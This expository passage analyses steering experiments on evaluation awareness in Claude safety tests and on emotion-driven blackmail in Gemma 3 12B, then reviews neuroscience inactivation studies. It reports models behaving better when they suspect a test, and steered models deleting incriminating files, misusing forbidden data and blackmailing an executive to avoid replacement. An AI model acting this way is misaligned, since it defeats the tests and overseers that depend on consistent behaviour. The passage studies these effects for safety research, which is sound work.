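Experiments that score a single word, like those on subject-verb agreement, avoid this problem, but their results may not carry over to longer answers. Raj (2026), in *How Far Can You Steer?*, chose steering vectors and strengths by how much they shifted a model's choice between two fixed answers. The shifts carried over well to new questions of the same kind, but unevenly to answers the models wrote freely.

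A single score for the whole answer can also hide a recovery. In the answer about probability, one attempt scored 0 and another scored 75. They average 37.5, a score that an answer could also get by being moderately off topic throughout.

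## Suppressing evaluation awareness in safety tests of Claude

Steering experiments also help AI companies decide whether a model is safe to release. Before release, they put the model in invented situations where it could do something seriously wrong, and count how often it does. The model may recognise that it is being tested, which researchers call evaluation awareness. Good behaviour is then less reassuring, because the model might behave worse when it thinks the consequences are real.

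Anthropic's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 System Card*, the safety report released with the model in 2025, describes an attempt to find out how much recognizing a test affects the model's behavior. In one set of tests, Claude Sonnet 4.5 said over 80% of the time that it seemed to be in a test, and it never misbehaved. The researchers then suppressed internal representations linked to that recognition and reran the tests.

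### Fourteen vectors and how hard they were pushed

Ten of the vectors the researchers suppressed were decoder directions of SAE features. Four of these features, including "fake or suspicious content" and "rationalism and AI safety", had become more active on tests of misconduct as training went on. The researchers found the other six by less systematic methods, such as looking at which features were active when the model mentioned a test. The last four vectors came from pairs of prompts. For example, the researchers subtracted the activations for "The following is a real scenario" from those for "The following is a fictional scenario".

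They then steered the model away from each vector at every token. They chose the strength by trial and error, looking for the largest effects that left the text coherent, and discarded answers that a classifier marked as garbled. For the SAE features, they scaled every vector to the same length, a fixed multiple of the average length of the residual vector at that layer. The four prompt-based vectors shared a multiplier instead, so their lengths varied.

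This scale doesn't relate the push to the features' natural values. Wherever a feature is inactive, the push takes it below zero, so the experiment is more like the negative clamps on Claude 3 Sonnet than like removing what the features normally contribute.

The main test used 100 honeypots, scenarios that give the model an opportunity for serious misconduct, such as deleting evidence against itself. The table also shows results from two other tests and, for comparison, results for the older Claude Sonnet 4 without steering.

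| Test | Sonnet 4.5 mentions a test | Misaligned actions, unsteered | Highest rate after suppression | Sonnet 4, unsteered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honeypots | Over 80% | 0% | 8–9% | About 11% |
| Sabotage of research | 100% | 0% | A few percent | Over 40% |
| Financial crimes | 10% | 0% | 0% | Not given |

On the honeypots, suppressing any of the 14 vectors made the model mention tests less often. The effect on misconduct was less consistent, and most vectors produced rates of zero or 1–5%. A rate of 1% corresponds to a single prompt, so only the higher figures are clear evidence of an effect.

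### Three explanations for the rise

The explanation that matters most for safety is that awareness of being tested had been restraining the model. This wouldn't require scheming, because recognising a test might remind the model of its ethical principles, as Anthropic points out. With or without scheming, the tests would overstate how well the model behaves in situations that don't look like tests.

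Another possibility is that the edit damaged the model's reasoning or its safety training. In one honeypot, the steered model worked through its routine tasks and deleted incriminating files without discussing whether it should. Unsteered models that misbehave in these scenarios usually reason about the misbehavior first. Anthropic suggests that the steered model might have been taking every available action without much thought, or that its reasoning had got worse.

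The vectors might also represent something besides awareness of tests. A feature for fake or suspicious content could help a model notice real fraud as well as contrived scenarios, and suppressing it might make the model too trusting, whether or not it believed it was being tested.

Anthropic considers it unlikely that the vectors directly encode ethics, because the paired prompts don't mention good or bad behaviour and the texts that activate the features don't seem to be about it. This is reasonable, but the evidence is about what the features detect, while steering depends on how their directions affect later layers. The evidence also does little to rule out that the vectors encode suspicion or caution, and "rationalism and AI safety" is hard to separate from the idea of an AI misbehaving.

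### What random features rule out

As a control, the researchers suppressed ten random SAE features with pushes of the same length. Real features are a better control here than random directions. These pushes reduced mentions of tests by less and produced no misaligned actions, so a push this large does not always make the model misbehave.

The control doesn't rule out damage specific to the chosen vectors. A random feature may have nothing to do with the honeypots, so pushing against it could disturb very little that the model needs there. A stricter control would use features that are equally active on the honeypots but unrelated to tests. The control can't rule out the suspicion explanation at all, since random features are unlikely to represent suspicion. Its pushes also matched the length of those used for the SAE features, but not of those used for the four prompt-based vectors, one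 of which produced the deleted files.

Some transcripts bear on whether steering simply damaged the model. Anthropic also ran 50 longer scenarios with weaker steering, in which another model played the user and the environment. In one, Sonnet 4.5 had to train a content filter and could access user data marked "Do Not Use". It normally left the data alone. With the "fake or suspicious content" feature suppressed, it used the data and wrote that doing so violated the policy. The steered model evidently still understood the rule, though a single transcript can't show that its judgement was otherwise intact.

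In another of these scenarios, the unsteered model said that the situation looked like a test and refused to take part. The steered model ran a mine for maximum production and treated the poisoning of villagers as acceptable. The unsteered model scored well because it refused, so its score is weak evidence of what it would have done if it had believed the mine was real.

Awareness of a test might also affect the model's behavior partly through what it writes, if remarking on the test makes it behave better afterwards. Anthropic notes that the results of the longer scenarios fit both this explanation and one in which an internal representation restrains the model directly. But in the honeypot with the deleted files, the unsteered model hadn't mentioned a test, so suppressing such a remark can't explain the change in behavior.

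A model may also be close to mentioning a test without doing so. To look for this, Anthropic exaggerated the differences between the two Sonnet models by choosing each token from adjusted logits:

$$\ell_{\text{amplified}} = \ell_{4.5} + \alpha\,(\ell_{4.5} - \ell_{4})$$

Here $\ell_{4.5}$ and $\ell_4$ are the logits of Sonnet 4.5 and Sonnet 4. In one honeypot where Sonnet 4.5 wrote nothing about a test, the amplified version with $\alpha = 1$ wrote that the scenario seemed designed to pressure it. This makes unspoken awareness more plausible, but doesn't show that this awareness affects what the model does.

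### Do the features matter without steering?

Anthropic recognised that it couldn't answer this by steering and looked for other evidence. The "fake or suspicious content" feature became more active on honeypots during training, and suppressing it increased misconduct, so the researchers think its growth is probably part of why misconduct fell. The argument would be stronger if they had changed the feature's activation only by as much as training did.

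The researchers also took ten answers to each of the 100 honeypots from an earlier version of the model, because the final version mentioned tests too often for the comparison they wanted. Among answers that didn't mention a test, the activity of the four features that had grown in training predicted misconduct slightly better than chance. The prediction was even weaker when they measured the features only on the prompt.

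In the prompt-only version, all ten answers to a honeypot share the same feature values, so any predictive power must come from differences between prompts. A prompt that looks more artificial may also offer a less tempting opportunity, so this is weak evidence of association. A better test would be to write a realistic and an artificial version of each honeypot and copy the features' natural values between them.

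### When suppression changes nothing

The rate of financial crime stayed at zero whichever vector the researchers suppressed. Anthropic takes results like this as a sign that the model's good behaviour is partly genuine. That may be right, but the model mentioned a test in only 10% of these scenarios, so there may have been little awareness to suppress.

A null result could also occur because the model represents "this is a test" in several ways and each edit targeted only one. Even if the model mentions tests less often, that doesn't rule this out, because a vector might affect only what the model says. The edit could also have been too weak, since its strength was limited to keep the text coherent. Even zero cases in 100 honeypots would be compatible with a true rate of up to about 3%.

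To check that suppression reveals the effect of awareness on behaviour, the researchers would need a case where they already know that awareness changes behaviour. Random features can't help with this check. *Tim Hua's Shortform* describes work that could provide such a case, with models trained to act differently during evaluations.

The same problem affects comparisons between the final Sonnet 4.5 and the earlier version from training. In the earlier version, suppressing almost any of the vectors eliminated mentions of tests, and misconduct rose more than in the final model, sometimes above Sonnet 4's rate. Anthropic concludes that later training also improved the model in ways that don't depend on awareness. But in the final model, suppression reduced awareness without eliminating it, and the remaining awareness might partly explain why misconduct rose less.

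This also weakens the comparison with Sonnet 4, which Anthropic treats as reassuring. With only 100 prompts, 8–9% and 11% are too close to rank the models, and complete suppression might have produced a higher rate.

### Desperation, calm and blackmail

Researchers have also steered misconduct through representations of emotion. *Steering blackmail through a model's emotional state*, a post on the forum LessWrong, describes an experiment in which Gemma 3 12B plays an assistant that discovers it will be replaced and that an executive is having an affair. The model blackmails the executive about two-thirds of the time.

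The author built a direction from 20 pairs of sentences, each pair describing one situation, once desperately and once calmly, and steered along it at layer 16.

| Steering | Blackmail | Coherent answers |
|---|---|---|
| Calm, strength 2 | 0% | 73% |
| Calm, strength 1 | 13% | 100% |
| None | 67% | 100% |
| Desperate, strength 1 | 80% | 80% |
| Desperate, strength 2 | 0% | 7% |
| Four random directions, strength 2 | 0% | 0% |

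Each setting had only 15 to 20 runs. The fall from 67% to 13% is still hard to explain by chance, but the rise to 80% could be due to chance. The last two rows show why a safety test needs to measure coherence, since incoherent output also lowers the blackmail rate.

The random directions show that a push towards calm disrupts the model's text much less than a random push of the same size. The post treats this as the best evidence that the calming effect is specific. But a direction built from real sentences probably stays closer to the model's natural states, so a direction for formal versus casual writing might also have left the text intact, and might also have reduced blackmail. Directions built from other pairs of sentences would be a better control. There was also no random control at strength 1, where the calm results were cleanest.

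The strengths are multiples of the constructed direction. The post doesn't compare them with how much the model's activations vary along that direction during the scenario, so we can't say whether the strengths fell within the natural range. Every random push at strength 2 destroyed the text, which suggests that pushes of that size were large.

The author also found a direction that predicted, by the end of the model's reasoning, whether it would blackmail. Given one run with blackmail and one without, the direction identified the blackmail run about 74% of the time. But steering along it reduced the blackmail rate only to 53–60%, a drop that could be due to chance. Removing the direction from every layer reduced the rate to zero, but only because the model's answers became gibberish.

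This direction and the emotional one have a cosine similarity of about 0.75. The author suggests that the remaining "25%" might be the emotional part that matters. But at a cosine of 0.75, the component of one vector perpendicular to the other has about 66% of that vector's length, so the directions differ by more than "25%" implies. They were also steered at different layers and on different scales, and the post does not establish whether this explains the different results.

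### Later models and other ways to ask the question

thezvi reports in *Claude Opus 4.6* that when Anthropic suppressed evaluation awareness in that model, it found "modest increases" in certain forms of misbehaviour. Anthropic repeated the suppression for Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026.

Anthropic's *System Card* for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 (September 2026) describes a method that reads the model's activations without changing them. The method uses natural language autoencoders, which Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues introduced in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (2026). One language model describes an activation vector in words, and another tries to rebuild the vector from the description.

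In a long conversation with an emotionally dependent user, these descriptions included "reward-model scoring example", although nobody had mentioned grading, and the model behaved well. In other cases, the descriptions suggested that the model represented its environment as fake, and it took an unauthorised action anyway. If evaluation awareness makes misconduct less likely in some scenarios and more likely in others, suppressing that awareness could change many individual decisions while leaving the average rate of misconduct the same.

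Anthropic later scored transcripts by whether such readings connected awareness to a choice the model made. For Mythos 5.2, 43% passed the threshold, compared with 35% for Mythos 5.1. In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cheema (2026) objects that the company gives little or no estimate of the direction or size of awareness's effect on behaviour. This seems fair. Scoring transcripts this way also assumes that awareness influenced the choice, but the readings only describe activations, so they show at most that awareness was present when the model chose.

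A simpler approach is to change what the model is told. peralice (2026), in *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, added a line to a honeypot saying the test was part of a benchmark measuring agents' behaviour. Fable 5.2 then cheated 7% of the time instead of 34%, while Fable 5.1 barely changed, from 57% to 53%. The activations came from a real prompt, so unnatural states are not a concern. However, the line may also have hinted at what the graders wanted, and the comparison covers only one environment.

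Neither approach directly shows how a model behaves when it has no reason to suspect a test. After the Sonnet 4.5 experiments, Anthropic concluded that it needed more realistic evaluations, which would reduce the need to infer that behavior from a steered model.

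## Silencing brain areas in songbirds, mice and monkeys

Suppressing a feature can change a model's behaviour by disturbing later components that don't need the feature's information. Neuroscientists can test directly for such off-target effects, meaning effects on parts the experimenter didn't aim at, by silencing a brain area for an hour in some animals and destroying it in others. If a behaviour depends on information from the area, destroying it should do at least as much harm as silencing it briefly, but in several experiments destroying it did less.

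### A song that survives the loss of Nif

Male zebra finches learn a courtship song when young and then sing the same few syllables in the same order each time. A brain area called HVC is thought to generate the song's timing, and a smaller area, the nucleus interface (Nif), sends excitatory signals to HVC. Otchy, Wolff and colleagues (2015), in *Acute off-target effects of neural circuit manipulations*, injected muscimol, a drug that temporarily silences neurons, into Nif on both sides of the brain. The birds typically sang within 20 minutes, but their songs lost their structure and sounded like the babbling of young birds. From this experiment alone, it would be reasonable to conclude that Nif helps to produce the song.

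Yet birds can sing normally without Nif. When the researchers destroyed it with a toxin, the birds were silent for a day after surgery and then sang much as they had before.

| Intervention | Effect on song |
|---|---|
| Silence Nif on both sides with a drug | Severely degraded within minutes |
| Inject the same dose just above Nif | None |
| Destroy Nif on both sides | None by the time singing resumed, two days later |
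| Destroy Nif on one side | Partly degraded for the first hours, normal by the second day |

The injections above Nif were closer to HVC than the injections into Nif, so the drug can't have ruined the song by leaking into HVC. Otchy and colleagues suspected instead that HVC stops working properly when it suddenly loses its usual input. One clue was that the drugged birds' syllables were similar in length to the syllables of birds that had lost HVC itself.

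To test this, the researchers recorded HVC's activity before and after destroying Nif on one side with an electric current. They destroyed more than 80% of it in 4 of 11 birds, and their main results come from those four. HVC's resting activity dropped immediately and then recovered with a time constant of 3.4 hours, which implies that about 97% of the loss was reversed within 12 hours. The pattern of activity during song took longer to recover, but by the third day it matched the old pattern as closely as the normal drift in such recordings allows. Across all 11 birds, HVC's activity changed more in those that lost more of Nif, which suggests that the lost input caused the change, not the current itself.

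The recovery probably came from homeostatic regulation, in which neurons adjust their own sensitivity until their activity returns to its usual level. Otchy and colleagues modelled HVC as a chain in which each neuron triggers the next and Nif gives every neuron extra excitatory input. Without that input, many model neurons failed to fire, so activity travelled more slowly along the chain and often stopped partway. Letting the neurons become more sensitive restored the activity. Real birds that lost Nif also sang more slowly and broke off early, then recovered. The researchers acknowledge that other mechanisms could produce the same pattern.

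Relearning is a less likely explanation, because the birds that lost Nif on both sides didn't sing at all between losing it and recovering their songs, and each bird's song came back in its old individual form.

### The same discrepancy in rats

The songbird experiments followed an accident with a rat. Ölveczky's group at Harvard had trained rats to press a lever twice, 0.7 seconds apart, each using its own precise sequence of movements. Injecting muscimol into the part of motor cortex that controls the paw severely impaired this skill. As Scientific American's *Brain Manipulation Studies May Produce Spurious Links to Behavior* recounts, Ölveczky accidentally damaged one rat's motor cortex during an injection, and the group decided to destroy the area and test the rat again. Ten days later, with no practice in between, it pressed the lever as well as before.

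This rat had received the lowest dose of muscimol in the study, and the drug had probably reached much less tissue than the lesion destroyed. Even so, the brief inactivation did more harm than the permanent lesion.

Otchy and colleagues also stimulated motor cortex in five rats using optogenetics, a method that makes chosen neurons respond to light. The light caused no visible movement while the rats were resting, but it disrupted their lever presses. Activating an area can therefore disrupt a behaviour that survives the loss of that area, just as silencing it can.

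The rat results provide less evidence about the mechanism. Nobody had yet mapped the circuits behind this skill, so the researchers couldn't record from a downstream area as they did with HVC.

### Instructive and permissive roles

Otchy and colleagues describe Nif's role in adult song as *permissive*. An area is permissive for a behaviour if the animal needs the area's activity at that moment but gets no essential information from it. An *instructive* area contributes information or a computation that the rest of the system can't get elsewhere. The same area can have different roles in different behaviours. Nif probably has an instructive role when a young bird learns to imitate a song, and rats need motor cortex to learn the lever task in the first place.

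Slonina, Poole and Bizley (2022) warn in *What can we learn from inactivation studies?* that an animal's recovery from losing an area doesn't show that the area was permissive, because another circuit could take over from an area that was originally instructive. The animal might also learn to solve the task using different cues. In one experiment on mice, silencing the cortex that processes whisker signals impaired a task, and mice that had lost this cortex recovered within about two days, but only with practice. This looks more like the mice finding another way to do the task than like a downstream area readjusting.

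### Switching visual cortex off, leaving it off, and switching it back on

Quintana, Bounds and colleagues (2025), in *Dissociating instructive from permissive roles of brain circuits with reversible neural activity*, designed an experiment to separate these explanations. They trained mice to lick when they saw a faint striped pattern, to find out what primary visual cortex (V1) contributes to this task. They measured each mouse's detection threshold, the contrast at which its success rate was halfway between its false-alarm rate and its best performance.

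The usual methods gave conflicting results. Briefly silencing V1 made the mice much worse at the task, but mice with V1 removed recovered much of their performance within a week. The lesions also killed many neurons in the visual thalamus, which sends signals to V1, so even the lasting deficit might not be due to losing V1.

The researchers then used a light-sensitive protein that silences neurons for as long as the light stays on. In separate recordings, V1's activity fell by 83% during brief illumination and by 76% during 40 minutes of continuous light, and returned to normal afterwards. They tested 13 mice in three stages:

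1. For six daily sessions, they silenced V1 on a third of the trials, chosen unpredictably. Detection was much worse on those trials.
2. For six more sessions, they kept V1 silenced from start to finish, about an hour a day. Detection recovered.
3. They went back to silencing V1 on a third of the trials. The deficit returned, and by the fourth session it was about as large as it had been at the end of the first stage.

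The first two stages leave several explanations open, and the return to intermittent silencing helps to choose between them.

| Why detection might have recovered | What should happen on the return to intermittent silencing |
|---|---|
| V1 only supported a downstream area, which has now adjusted to working without it | Little or no deficit |
| The mice have permanently relearned the task through another route | Little or no deficit |
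| The mice rely on V1 when it works and use another route only when V1 stays silent | The deficit returns |

Quintana and colleagues conclude that V1 is the default source of information for this task and that other regions can replace it. The mice could evidently detect the pattern without normal V1 activity, but once V1 was available again, they no longer did so on trials when it suddenly went silent.

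In sessions with continuous silencing, the mice succeeded about as often in the first fifth of a session as at the end of the previous one. This is evidence against one possible defense of the permissive explanation, that a downstream area that had adjusted to V1's absence could have readjusted overnight because V1 worked normally between sessions. If that had happened, the mice should have done badly at the start of every session.

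The downstream area is unlikely to adjust within a few minutes, which would be too quick for that comparison to detect. In a session between the first two stages, silencing was intermittent for the first half and continuous for the second. The mice had roughly half an hour to adjust to continuous silencing, but their detection was not reliably better than on the briefly silenced trials.

The timing of the recovery is less certain. According to the paper's text, detection had recovered by the first full day of continuous silencing, but the figure legend gives different p-values for the same comparison, which would mean the improvement wasn't reliable. The conclusion doesn't depend on that day, because on the sixth day of continuous silencing the mice did better than they did on silenced trials the day intermittent silencing fully resumed.

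The light also left about a quarter of V1's activity in place. The mice might have learned to use this weaker signal, in which case the "other route" could still run partly through V1. Slonina and colleagues suggest that the remaining activity may also look normal enough that downstream areas respond to it as a real signal, even though it no longer carries useful information. This could explain why mice with a working alternative route still failed on trials with brief silencing.

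The experiment doesn't show that V1 is instructive in Otchy and colleagues' strict sense, because the information V1 provides turned out to be available elsewhere. V1 is better described as a default source, which the intact brain normally uses but could learn to do without.

The method may also miss a permissive area. If a downstream area recovers as slowly as HVC's resting activity did, an hour of silencing would allow only about a quarter of its recovery. The animals might then show no improvement in the second stage, and researchers couldn't tell an area that merely supports the task from one the task requires.

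### Neighbours that the light never reached

Researchers often can't silence a whole area in a brain as large as a monkey's, and the tissue around the silenced part may respond in unexpected ways. In *Heterogeneous side effects of cortical inactivation in behaving animals*, Andrei, Debes and colleagues (2021) silenced excitatory neurons at one site in V1 while two monkeys tried to detect faint patterns. Activity at the site fell by about 25%, and about 0.3 millimetres away they found 214 cells or small groups of cells whose activity changed.

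| Change in neighbouring cells | Share of those that changed |
|---|---|
| Less active at every contrast | 42.5% |
| More active at low contrast, less active at high contrast | 28.5% |
| Less active at low contrast, more active at high contrast | 20.1% |
| More active at every contrast | 8.9% |

Stray light can't explain this, since it would have silenced the neighbours even when the screen was blank, but their activity changed only when the monkey saw a pattern. The suppressed neighbours also responded later than the cells under the light, after about 93 milliseconds instead of 31. In a simple model, Andrei and colleagues reproduced all four kinds of change by varying only how strongly the visual pattern drove the local input to each cell.

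The effect on behaviour was just as mixed, with silencing making detection significantly worse in 31.6% of cases and better in 26.3% across sessions and contrasts. Andrei and colleagues divided the sessions by how the neighbours responded. In ten sessions where most of the affected neighbours were suppressed at every contrast, the monkeys reported the faintest pattern on 9.3% of trials with silencing and 19.5% of trials without it. In the other eleven sessions, the researchers found no consistent change for that pattern.

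The researchers conclude that silencing impairs detection consistently only when the neighbours are suppressed too. This is plausible, but the evidence is thin. The drop in detection was barely significant (p = 0.04), and finding an effect in one group of sessions but not the other doesn't show that the groups differ. The researchers also tended to find more mixed and enhanced responses in sessions where they recorded more cells, so the division into groups partly reflects how well they sampled the neighbours. The recordings are stronger evidence that silencing one site can also change activity in the cells around it.

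Surgery can cause a cruder version of the problem. Monkeys have trouble relearning which object earns a reward after surgeons remove their orbitofrontal cortex, a region above the eyes, by suction. *Methods matter* (Bell and Bultitude, 2018) reviews later experiments that killed the neurons there with a toxin but spared the nerve fibres running past them. These monkeys relearned normally. Removing a small strip of tissue to cut those fibres caused the same difficulty as the suction surgery, so the original deficit had come from damage to connections between other regions.

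### Two ways to move the eyes

Bell and Bultitude also describe a case in which tests of necessity and sufficiency give different results. Monkeys, like people, look around with quick eye movements called saccades. Two brain areas, the frontal eye field and the superior colliculus, connect directly to the brainstem circuits that produce saccades.

Electrically stimulating either the frontal eye field or the superior colliculus makes a monkey's eyes move almost at once, so each area seems sufficient to trigger saccades. Destroying either one impairs saccades only for a while, so neither seems necessary in the long run. Destroying both causes a lasting impairment. An experimenter who destroyed only one area and waited for the monkey to recover might wrongly conclude that the area has nothing to do with eye movements.

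This resembles the circuit in which either of two features is enough, except that the monkeys had trouble at first after losing one area. An experiment in which researchers temporarily silenced the superior colliculus with a local anaesthetic suggests why. Stimulating the frontal eye field then produced a saccade only about half the time, and its endpoint was unusually variable.

Stimulating the frontal eye field is therefore reliably sufficient only while the superior colliculus is working. Bell and Bultitude interpret the results to mean that one area can replace the other, but only after the brain has had time to reorganise. The songbird results suggest another possible explanation, that suddenly losing the superior colliculus disturbs the brainstem circuits that both areas use. The stimulation experiment alone can't distinguish these explanations.

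### The dispute over "necessary" and "sufficient"

According to Nature (2018), the phrase "necessary and sufficient" appears in about 3,500 papers a year in genetics, cell biology and neuroscience. That year, Motojiro Yoshihara and Motoyuki Yoshihara argued that biologists should stop using it. In logic, the phrase means that two things always go together. Having four equal sides and four equal angles is necessary and sufficient for being a square, because every square has both properties and no other shape does. An experiment on a gene or a group of neurons never establishes anything so general. The Yoshiharas proposed "indispensable" and "inducing" instead.

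*A myopic view of "necessity and sufficiency"* (Anderson and Sternberg, 2019) replies that biologists use "necessary" as shorthand for the finding that removing a component stopped a process, and "sufficient" for the finding that adding or activating it made the process happen. On this reading, replacing "necessary" with "indispensable" makes little difference, because the new word could mislead a careless reader as easily as the old one does.

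This seems right about the words, but the shorthand leaves out the conditions of each experiment. Grace Lindsay argues in *Claims of necessity and sufficiency are not well suited for the study of complex systems*, an essay in The Transmitter, that sufficiency is always conditional. Stimulating an area may cause a behaviour only while the circuits downstream are in a particular state, which the experimenter usually hasn't measured. The frontal eye field is an example.

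The size of the intervention matters too. *From Engrams to Pathologies of the Brain* (Denny, Lebois and Ramirez, 2017) compares experiments on the dentate gyrus, a brain area involved in memory.

| Cells in the dentate gyrus | Silencing them | Activating them |
|---|---|---|
| All or most | Impairs forming a memory but not recalling it | Impairs both |
| A few per cent that were active during learning | Impairs both | Makes the animal behave as though it remembers |

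Whether the dentate gyrus is necessary for recall depends on which cells the experimenter silences. Denny and colleagues therefore recommend asking *under what conditions* an area is necessary.

Anderson and Sternberg point out that if activating a group of neurons causes a behaviour and silencing the same group prevents it, different members may be responsible for the two results. They recommend saying that the neurons are necessary and also sufficient "as a population". The same caution applies to the 147 SAE features for verb agreement.

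In *Causal circuit explanations of behavior*, Gomez-Marin argues more broadly that these tests show only that behaviour would have been different if the circuit's activity had been different, and that neuroscientists then present this as an explanation of the behaviour. An experimenter who reproduces a behaviour by activating a circuit under particular conditions still has to find out whether those conditions occur when the animal does it naturally. Anderson and Sternberg accept that the tests are only a first step, but argue that without them researchers can spend years studying something that merely accompanies the process they care about, as happened in research on the body's internal clock.

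The two sides also disagree about how to treat evidence from brief silencing. Anderson and Sternberg think it is dangerous to conclude that an area contributes nothing just because animals recover from losing it, since other circuits can compensate over days or weeks. Slonina and colleagues also favour temporary silencing for finding out what an area normally does, as opposed to what the animal can't do without it. Wolff and Ölveczky (2018), in *The promise and perils of causal circuit manipulations*, see value in such experiments but note that they are hard to interpret when a function is spread over a large network. In a Nature news article reprinted in Scientific American, Karl Deisseroth, a pioneer of optogenetics, says he isn't surprised by the rat and songbird results, because the brain operates on several timescales and any one manipulation may show only part of what it is doing.

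These positions can be reconciled. Brief silencing can make an area look more important than it is, and a lesion can make it look less important, so each result helps to interpret the other.

Anderson and Sternberg use a different test from Otchy and colleagues to distinguish permissive from instructive roles. Fuel is permissive for a car because the car won't move without it but doesn't go faster with a fuller tank. The accelerator is instructive because pressing it harder makes the car go faster. By this test, Gemma's unknown-name feature would count as instructive because the model responded to strong steering, although the feature's natural values had little effect. Otchy and colleagues' definition, which is based on information, is more helpful for finding out what an unedited model uses.

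### What carries over to a network with fixed weights

A language model's weights don't change while researchers test it, so it can't recover or relearn the task between runs. Setting a feature to zero has the same effect on a given input every time. If an ablation changes nothing, slow adaptation to the loss can't be the reason. The model can still adapt within a long answer, because its earlier text becomes part of its input.

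Because a language model doesn't heal, researchers also lose a useful comparison. HVC's recovery showed that the birds' songs didn't depend on information from Nif. If a later layer of a language model stops working because it has lost its usual input, it won't recover while the edit lasts, and the missing component will keep looking essential.

Researchers can use a different comparison. For example, suppose a late unit produces a behaviour when its total input exceeds 1. The rest of the network supplies 0.8 on prompts that should trigger the behaviour and 0.2 on others. An early component always adds 0.5.

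| Early component | Total on triggering prompts | Total on other prompts | Behaviour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unedited (0.5) | 1.3 | 0.7 | Only when it should occur |
| Set to zero | 0.8 | 0.2 | Never |
| Set to its average (0.5) | 1.3 | 0.7 | Only when it should occur |
| Clamped to 1 | 1.8 | 1.2 | Always |

The component carries no information about when the behaviour should occur, because its value is the same in both kinds of prompt. Setting it to its average shows this, as does copying its value from one kind of prompt to the other, which changes nothing. But zeroing the component abolishes the behaviour and clamping it high produces the behaviour everywhere, so it would usually be called necessary and sufficient.

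This risk is probably smaller for SAE features than for neurons or attention heads. Most SAE features are usually at zero, so later layers can't rely on them for constant support. This reasoning doesn't apply to clamping a feature far below zero.

The mouse experiment has no direct equivalent in a fixed network, because a fixed network can't adjust to continuous silencing. Researchers could imitate the experiment by training the model further with the feature held at zero until the behaviour returned. They could then restore the feature, train the model with it for a while, and remove it again. But each round of training changes the model, so this would mainly show how easily a model can learn to do without the feature and whether it goes back to using it. It would be weaker evidence about what the original model was doing.

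In other ways, language models are much easier to study. Andrei and colleagues reduced activity at their target by only a quarter, and Otchy and colleagues destroyed most of Nif in only 4 of 11 birds, whereas a clamp adds exactly the vector the experimenter specifies, at the chosen layer and tokens. It also can't leak into neighbouring tissue or cut passing fibres. A mouse's brain is never in exactly the same state on two trials, but researchers can run a model on the same prompt with and without the clamp. They can also record all downstream activity and hold later components at their unedited values to see which ones carry the effect.

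Animals may also notice the intervention. Slonina and colleagues point out that an animal might see the light or feel the cooling used to silence part of its brain, and then behave differently on those trials. Quintana and colleagues used a light shield and a masking light to prevent this. An injected concept is harder to hide from a language model, because the injection changes the activations the model uses to produce its answer, and some models can report such changes.

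Even an exact edit can have off-target effects, because every later layer takes the edited residual stream as input. Clamping one feature can raise some later features and lower others, much as silencing one site in V1 raised activity in some of its neighbours and lowered it in others. In a model, unlike in a brain, researchers can measure all of these changes.

Redundancy is also a problem in models, as it was with the frontal eye field and the superior colliculus. A model learns any backup or counteracting mechanisms during training, so they can mask a feature's effect immediately, whereas a brain may need time to reorganise.

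Neuroscientists still find it difficult to stimulate many cells in a natural pattern, which *Measurement, manipulation and modeling of brain-wide neural population dynamics* describes as an emerging challenge. Language-model researchers, unlike neuroscientists, can copy an entire activation vector from a real prompt. But most steering experiments push along a single direction, and even a copied vector can be unnatural in its new context.
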